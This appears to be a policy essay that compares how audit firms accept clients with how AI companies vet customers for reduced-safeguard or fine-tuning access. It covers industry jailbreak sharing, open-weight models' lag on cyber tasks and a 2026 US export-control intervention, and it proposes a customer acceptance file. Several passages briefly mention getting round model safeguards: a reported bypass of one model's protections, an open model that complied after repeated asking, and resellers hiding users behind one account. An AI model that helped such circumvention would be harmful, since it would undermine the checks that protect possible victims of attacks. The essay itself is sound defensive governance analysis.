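Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California savings bank that Charles Keating controlled, had three auditors in a few years. Arthur Andersen gave up the audit in the mid-1980s and Arthur Young took it on. Arthur Young approved Lincoln's accounts, and the partner who led the audit later took a job with Keating's group. In 1988 his successor clashed with Keating over how to account for a deal, and Touche Ross became the third auditor. Regulators seized Lincoln in April 1989, its failure cost taxpayers billions of dollars, and Keating eventually pleaded guilty to fraud. Arthur Young's change of partner led to a challenge to Keating's accounting that its original decision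 to accept Lincoln as a client had not.

The server maker Super Micro is harder to judge. EY became its auditor in March 2023, although Super Micro had paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle SEC charges over its accounting. In July 2024 EY raised concerns about governance and internal controls, and the board set up a special committee to investigate. EY resigned on 24 October, before the committee had finished and without issuing any audit reports, according to the investment platform Moomoo's summary of the company's filing. EY said it could no longer rely on what the managers and audit committee told it, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

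Super Micro hired BDO, a firm outside the Big 4, in November. On 2 December the company announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct and that EY's conclusions "were not supported by the facts". It did not expect to correct any past accounts, and its shares rose by more than 20% (ABC News, *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*). Outside lawyers and forensic accountants had helped the committee, according to Supermicro (2024). But Super Micro's board had formed the committee, and EY had questioned the board's independence from management.

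The review did find lapses. For example, nobody had told EY about a consulting arrangement with a former chief financial officer. The company promised to replace its current chief financial officer, but didn't do so until October 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*).

In March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder who had been on the board when EY resigned. Prosecutors allege that he helped divert $2.5 billion of servers containing export-controlled chips to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its second internal investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. EY's published concerns were about governance and financial reporting, so the arrest does not prove EY right. But the 2024 review had also covered export controls, so a conviction would make its findings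 less reassuring.

BDO took the client before the company published those findings, though BDO may have seen them privately. The decision was defensible if BDO planned a more thorough audit. An auditor's resignation is a strong reason to investigate a company, but a rule against auditing it afterwards would punish honest companies whose auditors had misjudged them.

In May 2024, hundreds of companies had to find a new auditor because of what their old one, BF Borgers, had done. The SEC permanently barred the firm from auditing companies that file with the SEC, accusing it of ignoring auditing standards in work that fed into more than 1,500 filings. The best-known client, Trump Media, hired Semple, Marchal & Cooper, a small firm in Phoenix, within days. A former client might have chosen Borgers because it asked few questions, or might have paid for an audit in good faith. A new auditor could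 not have found out which by asking Borgers, and the PCAOB warns that a suspended firm's work may be unreliable.

### What the old auditor can pass on

Predecessor inquiry, in which the prospective auditor questions the previous one, should slow this drift, but the client has to consent and the previous auditor may fear a lawsuit. It is much safer for that auditor to mention differences over the timetable than to say it thought the chief executive was lying.

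EY's resignation was unusually informative because Super Micro had to disclose it, and investors reacted the same day. Disclosures about dismissals seem much less useful. *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) describes University of Notre Dame research which found that the reasons companies must give the SEC for firing an auditor did not help predict whether they would later have to correct their accounts. The timing of the dismissal was a better predictor, as companies that fired their auditor after the second quarter were roughly 40% more likely to make a correction.

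Even a frank answer helps only if the new auditor is willing to act on it. The small firms that took on risky clients after a resignation did so even though they could find out about the resignation from public filings.

### What AI companies tell each other

An AI company's refusal is private, so the next provider won't learn about it from a public filing. The closest thing the industry has to predecessor inquiry is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. All the members signed it in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

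- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology. It planned a trial with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier model developers.

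Neither document mentions sharing the names of banned customers. Both give "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share, which could include a known hacking group and perhaps its accounts. Applying the phrase to a penetration tester with an expired certificate would be a stretch. The forum also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), so names do not reach a regulator through its agreement either.

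Some members may share more in particular cases. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information about violations of their terms to stop Chinese companies from copying their models through distillation, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, an article that cites Bloomberg. That information could identify account holders, but because its purpose is to stop distillation, it might never include a dishonest applicant for reduced safeguards.

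### Should they share a blacklist?

Suppose five companies each refuse 80% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones, the same rates as the first check in the earlier worked example. If everyone applies to all five and the companies' decisions are independent, about 67% of malicious applicants and almost all honest ones would find at least one company that accepts them.

If a refusal by any one company counted at all five, almost no malicious applicants would get in, but about 23% of honest applicants would be shut out everywhere. In practice, the companies would look at similar evidence and make many of the same mistakes, so sharing refusals would change the results less than this. One reviewer's error would still ban an honest applicant from the whole industry.

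The error would also be harder to correct. Each reversal, like the tens of thousands that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, would have to reach every other company, and some might already have acted on the ban.

Confidentiality is another problem. An application may include a passport, a client's name or a report on a hospital's weak points. Even if only the provider's refusal leaked, a testing firm could lose its clients. The forum says its system protects confidential information and complies with competition law, but doesn't explain how in its update.

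In the United States, competitors who agree not to deal with a customer risk a boycott claim, especially if the customer competes with one of them. Exchanging facts is safer if each company then decides for itself whether to deal with the customer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers who were behind on their payments, partly because each maker made its own decisions about credit.

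AI companies could follow the same principle and share evidence of confirmed misuse, such as stolen identity documents or an attack on a real network. A company that received a report would treat it as a reason to investigate. Refusals for missing paperwork would stay private. A provider could ask other applicants whether another company had banned them and request permission to contact that company. An applicant could lie, but the provider would have a clear reason to end access if it later discovered the lie.

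### Other ways to get a model

A refused customer may not need another application at all. The table shows what stands in the way on each route.

| Route | Who can still refuse or monitor the customer | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud platform | For reduced safeguards, the developer as well as the platform | The same model, if the developer approves |
| A product built on the model | The product's maker, and the developer through its agreement with the maker | Whatever the product lets through |
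| A foreign provider | That provider, under its own rules and its government's | A different model, possibly with weaker restrictions |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Nobody | A model that usually trails the best closed ones |

A refused customer usually can't get OpenAI's or Anthropic's restricted models through a cloud provider instead, because both companies require their own approval there too. Unofficial resellers are a bigger problem. If a reseller passes 200 people's requests through one approved account, the developer sees a single busy customer. The developer can look for signs of sharing, such as unrelated projects running at all hours, but a large security firm's traffic might look much the same.

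Even a product that does one narrow job can be misused. A criminal might subscribe to a service that scans servers for flaws and give it the address of someone else's server. The provider can ask the customer to place a code on the server first, which is better evidence of control than a promise.

A foreign provider can also vet and monitor the people who use its hosted models, but if it publishes the weights, a customer it refuses may be able to download the model instead. Sharing information about refused customers does little to prevent this. Amazon, for instance, joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, and its Ergo model is open-weight. Even if Amazon knew the name of every customer Anthropic had banned, it could not stop them from using a copy of Ergo.

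### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It takes an open model's score on a general index and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading US open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

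The comparison leaves out models that companies keep private. It also covers general ability, while a customer refused a cybersecurity model cares about hacking, where open models seem to trail by more. In October, Barry estimated the lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had fewer tests of this kind and considered them weaker evidence. It also cautioned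 that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

Neither cost nor safeguards will stop a refused customer for long. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after being asked again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

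### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a refusal is worth much more if they use it. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw that affects 1,000 servers, and each month the owners repair a quarter of those still exposed. An attacker who has to wait three months for a comparable open model will find about 420 servers still exposed, and one who waits six months will find about 180. If the owners repair only 5% a month, about 735 will still be exposed after six months.

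Published fixes can also help attackers by showing where the flaws were. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For flaws like these, the important delay is between publishing a fix and installing it. Refusing a customer a better model does not prevent an attack that an open model can already write.

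But the delay recurs each time models improve. If open models stay six months behind, a refused attacker stays about six months behind approved defenders, who can look for new flaws first each time. If the gap closed, defenders would lose that lead, and a refusal would do little more than inconvenience the applicant.

A delay of a few months may help less in biology than in software, because a software company can send out a repair overnight, while developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes much longer. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would still work by the time an open model could provide them. But the delay could be useful if governments used it to improve disease surveillance or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It would also prevent harm from anyone who gave up or was caught in the meantime.

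Alternatives also reduce the harm of wrongly refusing honest people, but perhaps by less. A criminal can use whichever open model is best, but a penetration tester whose clients forbid Chinese models would have to use Ergo, which in December was about three months further behind than Kimi. A refusal could delay the tester longer than the criminal.

Refusing a customer can also leave the provider with less information. If the person moves to a downloaded model, the provider can no longer see their requests, and it may have been the only one able to notice a planned attack. When an applicant raises doubts but has no confirmed misuse, it is often better to refuse the request for reduced safeguards but leave the ordinary account open, where the provider can still monitor requests and block the dangerous ones.

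## Who checks the company that does the vetting?

An audit firm that accepts the wrong client may later have to explain its records of that decision to an inspector, a regulator's lawyers or a court. AI companies mostly answer only to themselves for the customers they approve. But in June 2026 the US government began to influence who could use their newest models, and for a short time it chose some of the users itself.

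### What stands behind an auditor's file

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 issuers, and at least every three years if they are smaller but have public clients. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the teams. They also look at the firm's quality controls, including how it accepts clients, so a partner who signs an acceptance form knows that an inspector may later read it.

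The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) reports that in the 2024 inspection year, inspectors found that the firm had given its opinion without enough evidence in 19% of the audits they had picked at random. This does not mean that 19% of the accounts were wrong, or that the firms should have refused those clients. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a comparable failure rate for its approvals.

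The public learns less about how firms choose their clients. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB can't publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. That gives firms a good reason to fix them, but an investor may never find out that a firm used to accept clients without checking them.

Published sanctions are more informative, but they arrive late. The orders against Marcum came out in 2023, about two years after the firm took on most of its SPAC clients. They still helped other firms, because they described what Marcum's committee had failed to ask and how much work its partners had accepted.

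Private lawsuits are a weaker check on audit firms than their reputation suggests. The PCAOB describes investors' claims against audit firms as relatively rare. In a 1976 case against the audit firm Ernst & Ernst, the Supreme Court ruled that negligence is not enough to win under the main federal rule against securities fraud. An investor who shows only that a firm accepted a client carelessly would lose under that rule, though state law may offer another basis for a claim.

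Someone harmed by an AI company's customer has an even harder task. Investors in a failed company know who audited it because the auditor signed the opinion, but the owner of a hacked payroll server may never find out which model the attacker used, let alone how the attacker got access to it.

### The outside reviewer that the PCAOB dropped

*QC 1000* originally went further than inspection by requiring firms that audit more than 100 issuers to appoint at least one outsider, with no commercial or family ties to the firm, to an "external QC function". This person would have reviewed the firm's main judgements about whether its own quality controls worked. They could have asked why a firm that grew as fast as Marcum rated its client acceptance process as effective, though they would not have had to reread individual acceptance decisions.

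In 2024 the PCAOB told the SEC that independent external oversight was "essential to driving audit quality" at firms with many public clients. In September 2026, under new leadership, it voted unanimously to drop the requirement for it. The SEC approved the change on 2 November, as Bramwell reported, so the requirement will end before any firm has had to comply.

Audit firms had complained about cost and recruitment. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents them, wrote that some mid-sized firms could not identify a candidate because few qualified people were both interested and free of conflicts. Some candidates also worried that investors might sue them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected on procedural grounds that the requirement was not a "logical outgrowth" of the version released for public comment.

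To estimate the cost of the role it was abolishing, the PCAOB looked at pay in two similar jobs. Independent non-executives at UK audit firms earned about $142,000 a year on average, and outside directors of the largest US listed companies earned about $336,000. Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors replied that both jobs are much broader than the abolished role, so the figures overstate its cost. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Mahoney also said the PCAOB had overlooked a growing reason for outside scrutiny, private equity investment in accounting firms.

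Pay alone does not seem a strong reason to drop the role. Firms that could estimate the cost of *QC 1000* beyond international requirements put it at an average of $12.1 million a year, and paying one outsider $336,000 would be less than 3% of that. The difficulty of finding someone is a more convincing reason, but mainly for mid-sized firms. The board had considered keeping the requirement only for the five firms with more than 500 issuers, whose clients make up about 98% of the US stock market by value. George Botic, the only current board member who had voted on the original standard, supported the amendments overall but doubted that those five firms would have had much trouble with the requirement.

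The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made a better argument, which was that the reviewer would have had a reason to stay on good terms with the firm because the firm would have chosen, paid and evaluated them, and could have removed them. Ho reports that Logothetis thought a real safeguard would need independent control over the reviewer's selection, pay, evaluation and removal, which would be hard to arrange at a private firm.

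Duflo and colleagues found much the same weakness among pollution auditors in Gujarat, and it should worry an AI company that plans to hire its own outside reviewer. But it is as much a reason to make the reviewer more independent as to have none. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, and Congress responded to that conflict by creating the PCAOB rather than abolishing audits.

Logothetis also wants inspections to focus more on firms' quality controls, according to the PCAOB. Inspectors might then pay more attention to how firms accept clients. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has warned against shifting attention from individual audits to firm-wide controls, Thomson Reuters reports. The warning seems sound for client acceptance, because the partners in Gendron's interviews could make up their minds before following the written procedure. An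 inspector would have to look at particular clients to notice this.

### The US government enters access decisions

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, with the stated aim of promoting innovation and security by working with private companies (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

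Ten days later the government used compulsion anyway, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone.

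Better vetting would have helped only a little. A provider that approves a US hospital's security team has the hospital's registration number and perhaps the applicant's passport, but it may not know that one of the team's analysts is Canadian. Collecting every user's nationality would have let Anthropic keep more customers online, but it would also have created another large store of personal data to prepare for an order nobody had expected.

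The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and Amazon, as both an investor and a rival, had mixed interests. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so an outsider could not easily judge who was right.

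On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got the model back this way, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It had planned a general release. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default" but considered cooperating the best route to wider access. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

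Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test future models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The government and Anthropic now jointly review applications for the company's highest cybersecurity tier.

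### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

The US Commerce Department often tells companies by private letter that they need a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, these letters usually concern named buyers, such as a Chinese company that wants chip-making equipment. The letter to Anthropic covered every non-American in the world.

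Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

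The main difficulty is that an API customer never receives the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. If those opinions still hold, a question sent to Claude from Toronto does not make Claude an export. Commerce had also never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it is an odd basis for restricting a Canadian.

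Commerce's position has some merit. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason for concern. An API's answer can also contain a working attack, which a foreign intelligence service could use even without the model itself. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have wanted to control such outputs rather than AI models in general, though the letter's wording was much broader.

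A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has since lifted the controls, so a court may find little left to decide. In that case, the next company to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

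### Security and secret criteria

Officials defended the intervention on national security grounds. They feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. When the first exemptions were granted, a Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

The government can also contribute information that no provider has. An agency might already know that an applicant with convincing documents is a front for a foreign intelligence service, but it may not be able to tell the provider how it knows. This is a good reason to consult the government about the riskiest applicants, and to keep some of the evidence secret.

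It is a much weaker reason to keep the criteria secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press), De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review powerful models before release, but notes that roughly 100 organisations had received access without any published eligibility rules. Large companies could negotiate with officials, while researchers, smaller firms and charities had no route to access. De Mooy points out that export rules on encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, even when the government's assessment methods were classified.

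She proposes that the government publish its criteria for reviewing a model, set a time limit, and allow the model's release by default when the time runs out. A developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Most of this would work for customers too. A testing firm that the government has kept off a list needs to know whether the problem is its ownership, its security or a mistake about its name.

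The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, sees a greater danger. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it argues that the export controls worked as a threat to other developers, so a framework the government calls voluntary became a licence in practice. It describes a hypothetical administration that secretly declares its own party's campaign a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party. Nobody has reported anything like this, but no published rule would prevent it, and the public might not find out.

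The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the process. Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly described a "de facto" licensing system in October. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

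The administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about criteria. Officials may have had good reasons for each name on the June list, but outsiders who can't examine those reasons can't tell whether the decisions were careful.

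### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, goes beyond the June dispute and identifies three problems with how governments and companies control access.

Audit firms at least work from a published standard, but each AI company sets its own access tiers. A tester approved for OpenAI's Red tier may therefore have to prove the same things again to Anthropic, with different documents. Some security researchers also told RUSI that they did not understand what kind of access they had received or how freely they could test a model.

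Exclusion affects whole countries. The June letter showed governments outside the United States, including allies, that their hospitals and banks could lose access to a model overnight. RUSI expects this to encourage countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, many of them Chinese. Some of the projects it cites were under way before June, such as a Latin American model that Chile's president announced in February, so the controls can't have caused them, though they may well have strengthened the case for such projects.

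RUSI uses "capture" to mean that a government can pressure companies one at a time. Anthropic had little power to refuse after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and other developers could see what might happen to them. A company may also welcome the arrangement because being close to the government helps it win contracts. RUSI proposes a shared, published standard, which would let a company answer an unusual demand by pointing to what its competitors have agreed to do.

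In auditing, the firms more often put pressure on the regulator. The PCAOB dropped its external reviewer after audit firms and the Chamber of Commerce objected to it for two years. An AI regulator would have to withstand lobbying from a few very rich companies, and the companies would need some protection from the regulator.

RUSI admits that standards take a long time to write. It suggests agreeing on the basics first, such as what "trusted partner" means and what a company must do to become one.

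### Rules that could require vetting

The EU has the most developed law on powerful models, but it largely lets developers decide whether to vet customers. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure, but signatories can choose other measures instead.

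The Act lets the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the secret threshold in the US executive order. If a developer relied on vetting to keep a dangerous model safe, the AI Office could presumably ask how the vetting worked. But even the European rules are vague in places. For example, the Code doesn't define the "appropriate access" that developers should give outside evaluators.

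The US proposals mostly concern models. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June, comes closest to customer vetting, because a provider that needed a licence to serve certain foreigners would have to find out who they are. But providers would check customers' nationality and location more than their honesty, and the Act would not affect an American criminal.

De Mooy describes two other bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress adds the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which it calls early attempts to address some of the issues raised by the June controls. All four were proposals when these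 articles appeared in the summer. Independent audits could cover how a company approves its customers if Congress required it.

An older idea was to vet the customers of the companies that supply computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies verify anyone who used more than a set amount of computing for AI, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile the government specified. Egan and Heim preferred this to relying only on restrictions on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall a chip that has been sold.

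The scheme was aimed at people who train models. A criminal who wanted attack code from an existing model would need far too little computing power to reach the threshold. But the scheme would have covered a company that trained a dangerous model of its own, which API vetting misses.

The US government took up part of the idea. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some who trained large models. It had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The new administration also said it would drop a separate January 2025 rule that had extended export controls to model weights. Officials criticised that rule as a burden on American companies, which made the June 2026 letter more surprising.

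### Criteria, cases and inspection

These proposals and interventions mix up the jobs of setting the criteria for approving customers, deciding each case, and inspecting the decisions afterwards. Audit regulators set criteria and inspect decisions, but leave the choice of clients to the firm.

| Job | Audit firms | AI access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | The PCAOB publishes standards; each firm designs the details | Each company sets its own; the government has not published how it chose trusted partners |
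| Deciding cases | The firm | Usually the company; the government chose partners in June and helps with Anthropic's highest tier |
| Inspecting decisions | The PCAOB, with some findings kept private | No regular public inspection |

The division lets the PCAOB criticise Marcum for accepting too many SPACs, because the PCAOB did not approve any of those clients. If it had, its inspectors would have been investigating their own colleagues. A government that helps choose an AI company's customers has the same problem, so somebody else should inspect the cases in which it took part. An inspector general or a court might be able to do this without making the evidence public.

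Leaving decisions to the company also makes it easier to see who is responsible. If Anthropic and a federal agency both approve a customer who then attacks a power grid, each can say it relied on the other.

A government might still want a veto over who gets a few extremely dangerous capabilities, because one mistake could do too much harm before the next inspection found it. It could not sensibly use that veto on thousands of penetration testers. Negotiating over just 100 organisations took two intense weeks in June, although much of that time went on the dispute over the model itself.

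Inspection is the job the US government has neglected most. Inspectors would need criteria, though officials would not have to approve anyone. The PCAOB could measure Marcum against published standards and Marcum's own written policy. Someone inspecting an AI company's approvals today would have little to measure them against except the company's own rules.

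## What would an acceptance file for API or fine-tuning access contain?

The file below is a proposal that no AI company uses and nobody has tested. It combines the questions audit firms ask with checks meant to prevent the mistakes that Andersen, Marcum and the others made. A provider would need to adjust details, such as the expiry dates, as it learned from its own cases.

### How much checking each customer needs

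Most customers should have no file. A shop whose chatbot answers delivery questions needs only an account, a payment method and automated monitoring. OpenAI, for instance, may hold back an answer when it detects possible abuse of its API, run more checks, and stop the request if a check fails.

A business that serves many people through one account can label each request with a code for the person who made it. Google made such labels generally available in November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The labels help Google act against one abusive user without cutting off everyone else on the account.

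Above ordinary use, the effort should rise with the danger of what the provider unlocks:

| Level | What the access unlocks | What the provider needs | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | Ordinary API use | Account details and automated monitoring | No fixed date |
| Short file | Defensive security work with fewer refusals; fine-tuning a weaker model for style or format | Identity, purpose and secure sign-in, with software making most decisions | After 12 months |
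| Full file | Writing exploits; fine-tuning a capable model | All nine items below, a reviewer and an approver | After six months at first, then 12 |
| Full file with a second approver | Abilities that could help someone cause mass deaths or disable essential services | All nine items, a specialist from outside the company, and two approvers who can each refuse | After six months |

A harmless purpose should not lower the level of checking. This rule comes from *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which sorts AI systems into three tiers based on their capability, autonomy, field of work, and use and safety record. Each system goes in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. By the same logic, a college that wants an exploit-writing model for a course would need a full file, because its students could use the model to attack a real network as easily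 as a testing firm could. That seems harsh on the college, so the provider could instead offer a version that works only on the college's practice servers, which would need less checking because it could do less.

Toh and Jain would rather have an independent body define the tiers, because nobody verifies the ones developers assign themselves. Until such a body exists, the provider has to set its own tiers and should publish them.

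Levels should also come down when the danger turns out to be small or anyone can get the same ability elsewhere. In November Google stopped requiring approval for AlphaGenome, its model for predicting the effects of changes in DNA. Google did not explain why in its notice. Whoever lowers a level should write down the reason, as they would for a single customer.

### The nine items

| Item | Question | Acceptable evidence | Who decides | What reopens the file |
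|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Who is applying, and who owns or controls them? | Registry entry, photo ID, names of everyone with a tenth of the shares or special rights | Reviewer | A new owner, director or signer |
| Record and integrity | How have these people behaved before? | References, court and press searches, answers about earlier bans | Reviewer | A serious allegation, a ban elsewhere, a false answer |
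| Stated purpose | What is the work, and who agreed to it? | A contract or research plan that the client or institution confirms | Reviewer, with a specialist | A new kind of work |
| Need for this level | Why would a lower level not do? | Legitimate requests that the ordinary model refused | Specialist | Little use, or a lower level that now does the job |
| Customer's security | Could someone else use the access? | Sign-in settings, a list of devices, an outside security report | Provider's security team | A stolen key, a lost device, a break-in |
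| Provider's capacity to monitor | Can the provider notice misuse and stop it in time? | A named monitor, a response time, that person's current workload | Head of monitoring | Too many customers per monitor, or a missed alert |
| Conflicts of interest | Does anyone involved gain from the answer? | Declarations by staff; a list of investors, suppliers and rivals | Compliance officer | A new investment or contract, or a reviewer who changes jobs |
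| Conditions | What must stay true? | Signed terms, and settings the provider controls | Approver | A breach, or a request to change the terms |
| Expiry | When does access end if nobody acts? | A date in the account system | Approver | One month before the date |

For the first three items, the reviewer should get at least one piece of evidence without using contact details that the applicant supplied. For example, if a testing firm names a hospital as its client, the reviewer should get the phone number from the hospital's own website, because a dishonest applicant could give a friend's number.

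The ownership question covers investors' rights as well as their shares. An investor with 15% of a laboratory and a right to see all its results may matter more than a pension fund with 30%.

A provider is unusually well placed to judge whether an applicant needs fewer refusals, because it can often look up which of the applicant's requests its model refused. An applicant who has never received a refusal probably doesn't need fewer. Relying on these records would be unfair to applicants who are new to the provider or whose traffic it doesn't store, so they should be able to describe their work instead.

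The head of monitoring needs the power to refuse a customer the reviewer would approve, since Marcum's acceptance committee never asked whether anyone had time to do the work. Suppose a provider has ten reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours a year on files, or 15,000 hours in total. A new full file takes eight hours and a renewal takes three. If the provider already has 1,000 approved customers who renew twice a year, renewals take 6,000 hours. The remaining 9,000 hours are enough for 1,125 new files, before counting the renewals those will need. A provider that plans only for new applications will fall behind in its second year.

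Access should end on the expiry date unless someone decides to renew it. Otherwise, a customer could keep access for years because a busy reviewer never looked at the file. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. Repeated alerts should also reopen a file before its expiry date, even if each one has an innocent explanation.

### Approving, refusing and appealing

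Someone has to be responsible for the decision to accept or refuse a customer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies that 12 AI companies had published for managing catastrophic risks. It found the policies unclear about who held the final decision or a veto, and it scored seven of the 12 companies zero on involving internal auditors. These policies concern models rather than customers, and a company may have better arrangements than it publishes. Still, if a provider has not decided who can stop a model's release, it may well not have decided who can refuse a large customer.

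The reviewer collects the evidence and recommends an answer. The approver decides, and should work outside sales. Each writes their name in the file.

Approvals need a written reason as much as refusals do. Refused applicants will demand an explanation but accepted ones won't, so a careless approval can go unexamined until something goes wrong. The reason should name the main worry about the customer and the evidence that outweighed it. For example, an approver might write that the client confirmed the contract by phone, that the main worry is attacks outside the agreed addresses, and that monitoring should catch these within an hour, which someone can later check.

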